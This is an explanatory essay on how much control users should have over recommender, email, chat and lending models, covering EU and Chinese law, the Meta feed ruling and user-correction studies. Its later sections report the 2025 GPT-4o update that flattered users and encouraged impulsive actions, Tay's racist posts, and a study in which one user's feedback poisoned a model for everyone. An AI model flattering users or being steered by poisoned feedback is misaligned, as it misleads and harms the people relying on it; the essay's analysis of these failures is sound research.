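Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options for changing those parameters, but Article 27 does not require them to offer any. If a platform has several options for ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from where the ranked content appears.

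Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide at least one option in each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

The explanation platforms must give has little bearing on the choice they must offer. Terms and conditions describe a system in general, so they don't explain why a user saw a particular video, and she doesn't need to know that to turn profiling off. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act also lets her reject profiling only as a whole, so an editable list of interests like Instagram's goes beyond what it requires.

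Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because the option to use a feed without profiling was hard to find and the apps did not keep the user's choice. AFP's *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram switched people back to the profiled feed whenever they closed the app or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that the apps "do not sufficiently empower Dutch citizens to make free and autonomous choices". It ordered Meta to preserve each user's choice and make the option directly and easily accessible. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory identifies a breach of Article 27.

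In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld these orders on 10 March. It also raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the original maximum after 50 days, which the judges thought too weak an incentive. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta said it had made the changes on 6 January, although about 4 per cent of users would not see them until mid-March.

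The appeal left the main legal question open. Meta had stopped disputing the breach in these urgent proceedings but said it would dispute it in a full trial, so the appeal judges did not re-examine it. They rejected a complaint that the small downward arrow beside "For You" was too obscure, since many apps use that symbol for a menu. Bits of Freedom also objected that people who chose the unprofiled feed lost some functions of the app. The judges disregarded this objection because the group had not attached a claim to it, so it remains unclear how much worse a company may make the alternative.

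The DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) warns that such designs can cause choice fatigue, in which people give up on a setting they must keep finding and restoring. Article 38 had already covered Facebook and Instagram for two years when the district court ruled. EU DisinfoLab's *David vs Goliath in the DSA era* points out that the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, had not acted when Bits of Freedom sued. The right therefore did little for many users until a private group enforced it. The ruling shows only that Dutch users can keep their choice. The appeal judgment contains no figures on how many of them chose the unprofiled feed or whether they preferred it.

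China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their recommendations. Companies must also offer either recommendations that don't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Article 17 also requires them to let users select or delete their user tags, which are labels, such as "running", that a company assigns to a person to target recommendations.

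Of the rules on feeds, this one comes closest to letting people correct what a system has inferred about them. A user can delete one tag and keep the rest. But deleting a tag changes only her personal layer, and Article 17 does not specify whether the company may infer the same tag again when she next watches a video about running. The rules also direct companies to promote what the government calls mainstream values, so users choose within limits the state sets.

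### Who can change the shared model

A few other provisions affect which data a model can use. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a company to erase her data or, in some circumstances, object to its use, but she can't decide how the model treats anyone else's data. Article 22(4) generally forbids automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Like feature-level feedback, it determines which inputs may count, but lawmakers made that choice for everyone, and an individual can only invoke the rule.

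An individual's challenge can still force a company to change its model. Suppose CK proved that Dun & Bradstreet's score unlawfully relied on ethnic origin. The firm could not just correct her score and keep using ethnic origin for everyone else. It would have to change the model, but its staff, not CK, would decide how, and a court or regulator would judge whether the change was enough.

Once its postponed rules apply, the AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the staff who oversee them can disregard, override or reverse individual outputs. A loan officer could then reverse a refusal, but the applicant could only try to persuade the officer to do so.

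Public authorities have more power over shared models than any user. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, demand access to the systems it supervises, including AI systems that are part of very large platforms. It can order corrective action and impose daily penalties on companies that don't comply. Users can send it complaints, and officials then decide whether to investigate. A health worker in the EXMOS study proposed a review panel that would have considered any change that might improve the model, whereas the AI Office acts on breaches of the law. A user who knows how to improve a lawful but mediocre model has no legal right to have the company consider the improvement.

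## Choosing how much control to attach to an explanation

The law sets some minimum duties for lenders and large platforms but leaves most decisions about user control to designers. Designers who show an explanation must choose who may act on it, what those people may change, how far and how fast a change spreads, how to undo it, and what to tell the user about its effect. These choices depend on one another because a change that spreads further needs more checking and is harder to undo.

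### Who gets control

Liu and Xu propose giving people more authority over an AI system as the risk of its work increases. The system could handle routine work such as data entry by itself. For moderate-risk work such as content moderation, it would suggest decisions under human supervision. In high-risk work such as surgery, it would only assist the person who makes the final decision. This is a sensible guide to how closely someone should check a system, but it doesn't specify who should check it. In lending, a loan officer could make the final decision while the applicant has no influence over it. It is also a poor guide to how much users should be able to adjust, since they can experiment most safely where the risk is low.

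*You should not control what you do not understand* argues that people who control a model without understanding its behaviour may cause serious errors, so designers should explain the model to them. An experiment on lending suggests that explanations may not be enough.

In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) showed 388 people the decisions of a model trained on a bank's loan records. Participants didn't need to know anything about lending. They could see how much weight the model gave each fact about an applicant, compare similar applications and suggest different weights.

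The model's acceptance rate for foreigners was 0.718 times its rate for citizens, so if it accepted 50 per cent of citizens, it would accept about 36 per cent of foreigners. A common US standard treats a ratio below 0.8 as discrimination.

Of the 230 people who suggested new weights, half would have raised the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and half would have lowered it, to 0.63. Combining everyone's suggestions raised the ratio to 0.814. The two halves gave similar weights to nationality but differed over other facts, including loan type and credit risk. Someone who wanted to help foreign applicants could therefore have harmed them by changing a weight that seemed unrelated to nationality.

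These results favour letting a group contribute to a lending model over letting any one member change it. But the ratio is only one measure of fairness, and it doesn't show whether the new decisions were more accurate. Many participants judged fairness by whether applicants could afford their loans. Someone still has to choose a measure and test the combined result against it. Nakao and colleagues want users to contribute to decisions about fairness but not to make them alone.

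Asking outsiders to judge a lending model also raises a privacy problem, because they have to look at other people's applications. Nakao's participants saw anonymised records that included age, income and loan purpose. If a bank showed such records to its customers, one of them might recognise a neighbour. The bank could appoint a small panel bound by confidentiality, or use invented applications, although invented ones might not reveal faults that arise with real ones.

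The work is also demanding. Nakao and colleagues paid their participants but still discarded the data of another 155 people who finished implausibly fast, didn't use the interface or left questionnaires incomplete. A bank that relied on unpaid customers would probably get usable input from a smaller share of them.

### What users can change

Users can correct a model's outputs or its reasons. The email experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues make it possible to estimate what each kind of correction is worth. A model that is right 76.5 per cent of the time makes 1,000 × (1 − 0.765) = 235 errors in 1,000 emails. After a participant had named three words for each of 20 emails, the weak model's average accuracy rose to 86.2 per cent, or 138 errors, which is 97 fewer. The strong model went from 94.4 to 95.8 per cent, which is only 14 fewer. The errors per 1,000 emails were:

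| | No correction | Labels for 20 emails | Words for 20 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 235 | 164 | 138 |
| Strong model | 56 | 49 | 42 |

Sessions lasted just under 23 minutes on average, including the instructions and questionnaire. Suppose naming the words takes 15 minutes, and finding and moving a misfiled email takes half a minute. The user recovers those 15 minutes once her corrections have prevented 30 errors. At 50 emails a day, that takes about 310 emails, or six days, with the weak model and about 2,140 emails, or six weeks, with the strong one.

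A correction has a larger effect if it changes a model that many people share. If 1,000 people each receive 1,000 emails, the same 15 minutes of work on the strong model would prevent 14,000 errors, but a bad correction would also affect all 1,000 people.

The averages also don't show how many new errors the model made. A net improvement of 14 could mean that the model corrected 14 mistakes and made no new ones, or that it corrected 40 and made 26 new ones. Results for the strong model had a standard deviation across participants of 0.8 percentage points, or 8 errors per 1,000. If they followed a bell curve, about one participant in 25 made the strong model worse by naming words. By the same calculation, practically nobody made the weak model worse.

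A designer could therefore invite detailed corrections while a model is new and rely mainly on labels once it works well. With the strong model, naming words prevented only seven more errors per 1,000 than correcting labels. People should still be able to correct a reason when one particular mistake keeps recurring, since an average barely reflects a fault that affects one person every day. A designer should also count different kinds of errors separately, because a spam filter does more harm by hiding a job offer than by letting an advertisement through.

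Users should not directly control the factors in a model's decision that they would gain from changing. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, a follow-up to Nakao's study, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) let 58 people adjust another lending model. Those who changed the weight on income proposed roughly quadrupling it on average, and those who changed the weight on owning property proposed a similar increase. They weren't applying for loans, so they had nothing to gain. An applicant who owned a house might also suggest giving property more weight, and the bank couldn't tell from the suggestion alone whether she was sharing her knowledge or trying to help herself.

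Explanations can let people game a system even without a feedback channel. Suppose a bank tells applicants that it favours people with at least $2,000 in savings. An applicant could borrow the money from a relative for a week and pass the test. She would be no more likely to repay the bank, unlike someone who seeks recourse by paying off her debts. If many people did this, savings would stop predicting repayment, and the bank might start refusing honest applicants who had saved the money themselves.

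The bank could use facts that are harder to fake, such as the average balance over a year, and check them. Keeping the criteria vague would also make gaming harder, but honest applicants would struggle to find mistakes or improve their chances. Secrecy is easier to justify in spam filtering, because a full list of the words that trigger a filter would show spammers what to avoid.

### How far a change reaches

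Even when a model has only one user, a correction can have wider effects than she intended, as happened with "pitch". She wants the model to make her correction and change nothing else, but a model that also has to fit its data may be unable to do both.

In *Digging into User Control* (2020), Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues studied this conflict in topic models, which sort documents into topics and describe each topic with a list of words. They asked 100 people to organise about 9,000 tweets complaining about airlines, and analysed the results of 95. Participants could add, remove or reorder words, and merge, split or delete topics. Each person used one of three versions of the software, which handled these instructions differently.

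The researchers scored how closely the model followed each instruction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). The score could be negative when a user reordered words. For example, if a user moved a word up two places but the model put it one place below its original position, the score was −0.5. To measure instability, they counted how many of the top 20 words changed in topics the user hadn't touched.

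One version scored 0.82 for obedience and changed only 3 per cent of the words in other topics. But it took about 20 seconds to update, and its final topics scored worst on a standard measure of how well the words in a topic belong together. The fastest version took 15 seconds and scored about the same for obedience, at 0.84, but it changed 12 per cent of the words in other topics. The third was equally unstable and scored only 0.70 for obedience. A model can therefore score well on both obedience and stability, but it may be slower or describe the data less well.

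Participants were bothered more by the model not following their instructions than by instability. When asked what had been unexpected, 35 mentioned a lack of control and 12 mentioned instability. Some liked the instability when it brought up something interesting, but others didn't, including one who removed a word and found it again in a later topic. *User Ex Machina* (2021) describes a more serious possibility, in which a seemingly minor correction rearranges all the topics and the user can't tell whether it helped.

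Stability matters more when people have learned where a model tends to fail. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who trusts a program's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then updates the program, which becomes more accurate overall but makes mistakes about those patients. The doctor keeps trusting it and makes worse decisions.

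In an online game used to test the idea, players decided whether objects were defective. They could accept the advice of a program called Marvin, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer by another method that earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

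Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent for some players. These players earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than players whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

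Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 850. If the new version still gets 720 of those 800 right, it has corrected 130 old errors and made 80 new ones, and *C* is 720/800 = 0.9. Real updates can score much lower. When the researchers retrained a simple model of hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, it predicted better overall, but *C* was only 0.40.

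A developer can discourage an update from introducing new errors by minimising *L* + λ*D* in training, where *L* is the usual measure of error, *D* is the same measure applied only to cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much *D* counts. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often make an update somewhat more compatible without losing much accuracy, but that making it highly compatible could reduce accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted updates to individual users, which improved the trade-off on average, although the gain varied widely.

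Correcting a shared model updates it for everyone who uses it, so if Alice changed her firm's email sorter, her colleagues might have to relearn when to trust it.

Combining many people's corrections doesn't reliably prevent this kind of harm. In a second study, Taka and colleagues gave each of 66 people a personal copy of a lending model. After each correction, the program retrained the copy and showed its new accuracy and fairness. The researchers later trained one shared model on everyone's corrections. To compare acceptance rates, they divided the least favoured group's rate by the most favoured group's. For age, this ratio fell from 0.68 in the original model to about 0.64 on average in the personal copies that used both labels and weights, and to 0.53 in the shared model.

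Nakao's group produced a fairer model than many of its members did individually, but Taka's group produced a less fair one on this measure. Taka's participants may have shared misconceptions, which combining corrections can't cancel out. Many of them also judged the same applications, so the shared model received repeated and sometimes conflicting labels. Participants saw only how their corrections affected their own copies of the model, so nobody could have noticed the combined effect and stopped.

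Sincere feedback can also make a shared model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In training, a program scores a model's answers on several measures, such as correctness and safety, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

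A simplified example shows how such a measure could encourage flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the other measures and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and the model learns to flatter even though users rated both answers honestly.

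OpenAI changed several other things in the same update, including how the model used memory, and thinks the changes together weakened the measure that had kept flattery in check. It is therefore unclear how much the ratings contributed. Asking people for reasons might have helped, since a thumbs-up can mean that an answer was correct or just pleasant. But some people may not realise that they liked an answer because it flattered them.

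Other evidence on feedback to chat models is mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes feedback as a noisy guide for training and cites a user who praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that feedback contains information a model can't infer on its own, which is a reason to filter it rather than discard it. Filtering also has to deal with deliberate poisoning, since *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's feedback could change a model's answers for all users.

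OpenAI's first response to the flattery problem included giving users more control. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users, and promises a choice of personalities. Letting users choose makes sense for tone, but it is a poor remedy for bad advice because the people most easily swayed by flattery may be the least likely to turn it off. Companies still have to make the default safe for people who never open the settings.

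### How fast a change acts

Slow updates were the most common complaint in the topic-model study. Of the 95 participants, 42 disliked the slowness, while 21 complained about a lack of control. Immediate updates also suit steering by trial and error, so they are usually the best choice for a personal layer.

Changes to a shared model need to be checked before they reach other users. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning. By the next day, Tay had posted racist messages. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised on 25 March for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". If a chatbot learns from the public while talking to them, nobody can check what it has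 learned before other people see the results.

But a delay only helps if someone uses it to look for the right fault. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal that it flatters them too much.

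The timing of feedback also matters. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone who asks whether to leave her job can rate the answer's tone immediately, but she may not know for months whether the advice was good.

Designers can apply a correction to the user's own copy at once and queue it for review before it changes the shared model. Alice's mail would move immediately, and someone at her firm would test her correction on other people's messages before adopting it. This also reduces the pressure to approve changes quickly, because the person who asked for one already has it.

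### How to undo a change

People rarely use an undo button, at least in short sessions. Participants in the topic-model study made about 31 changes each, or nearly 3,000 in total, and undid 58 of them. They reversed 10 per cent of their topic deletions, although the software had deleted exactly what they asked it to. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that these people were experimenting to see what else would change. A reliable undo button makes such experiments safe, so it may be useful even if people seldom press it.

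Undo helps only when people recognise a bad change. Of the 95 participants, 98 per cent thought they had improved their topics, but only 42 per cent had done so by the researchers' measure. The measure may explain part of this gap, because it averages over all topics and uses only their top words, while a user may care about just a few topics. Still, such a large gap suggests that some people kept changes that made their topics worse.

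A button that reverses only the latest action also helps little when the harm appears weeks later. A dated list of changes, showing which outputs each one affected, would let Alice find the hockey rule that has started to misfile her mail. Smith-Renner and colleagues also recommend letting people lock parts of a model they are happy with, which prevents some unwanted changes.

A shared model is harder to repair. OpenAI first changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. It could do this because it had kept that version, but it lost whatever the update had improved. Removing one person's influence from a trained model usually requires retraining it without that person's feedback.

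To make repairs, a company needs a record of who gave which feedback, and that record creates a privacy risk. A list of topics that someone has asked a feed to hide may reveal an addiction or a bereavement more clearly than the posts she has watched. A company can keep personal settings on the user's device where possible, delete feedback once it is no longer needed for repairs, and promise not to use corrections for advertising. A person who corrects a false inference should not have to supply the true answer. For example, she might want a chat assistant to stop assuming that she is poor without telling it what she earns.

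### What to tell the user about its effect

It is best to show users the effect of a change before they make it. In *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*, Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues (2020) tested a design that let people preview the result of liking an item, with the changes highlighted. People preferred it, said it was more transparent and became more selective about what they liked. An email program could likewise list the messages that a new word weight would move, whereas EluciDebug marks them only after the change.

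A preview should include a sample of cases the user wasn't thinking about. It should not reduce the effect to a single score for people to optimize. Too much detail also causes problems. In Taka's second study, 21 of the 66 participants found the interface complex or confusing, and 17 said they had too much information or too little time.

The user also needs to know whose results will change, when and for how long. A thumbs-down button could mean "applied to your feed until you remove it" or "sent to our reviewers, who will reply within a month", which give the user very different powers. If reviewers reject a proposal, they should say why.

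Sometimes a system can't do what the user asks. Smith-Renner and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to add a word that doesn't occur in any of the documents. They suggest that the software could explain why this is impossible or add the word to the display without changing the model. Explaining is much better. Changing only the display makes the explanation less faithful, because the list then contains a word that the model doesn't use, and it produces a placebo control unless the software makes clear that the model hasn't changed.

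Other users of a shared model also need to be told when it changes, because they may have learned when to trust it. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes lacked detail. A notice that a program now makes more mistakes about elderly patients would help Bansal's doctor more than a notice that its overall accuracy has risen.

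### Four cases

The right level of control depends mainly on whether the user is the best judge of the result, whether she gains from distorting it, and who is harmed if she is wrong.

| Case | Level of control | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | The user corrects labels and sets rules for senders and words in her own mail, with immediate effect and a way to undo them. Her reports reach the shared filter only after checks. | She knows which messages she wants, and her mistakes affect only her. Spammers can send false reports and would exploit a full list of the shared filter's criteria. |
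| Social feed | The user edits topics and sets fixed rules for her own feed, which last until she removes them. She can report misclassified posts, and surveys of randomly chosen users inform the shared ranking. | Her tastes should decide her own feed but not other people's. A post's subject is the same for everyone, so correcting it helps all users. Surveys limit the influence of the most active people. |
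| Chat assistant | The user sets the tone and can see, correct or delete what the assistant has inferred about her. Her ratings are one of several influences on the shared model, and developers test for flattery before each release. | She can judge whether an answer suits her, but often not whether it is true. Ratings that are harmless one at a time can together teach a model to please people. |
| Loan decision | The applicant gets reasons, corrects her data and can have a person review the decision. She can propose a change to the model, but a panel tests it and the bank decides. | She knows her own circumstances but gains from a favourable rule. A change affects other applicants, and even well-meant changes can make lending less fair. |
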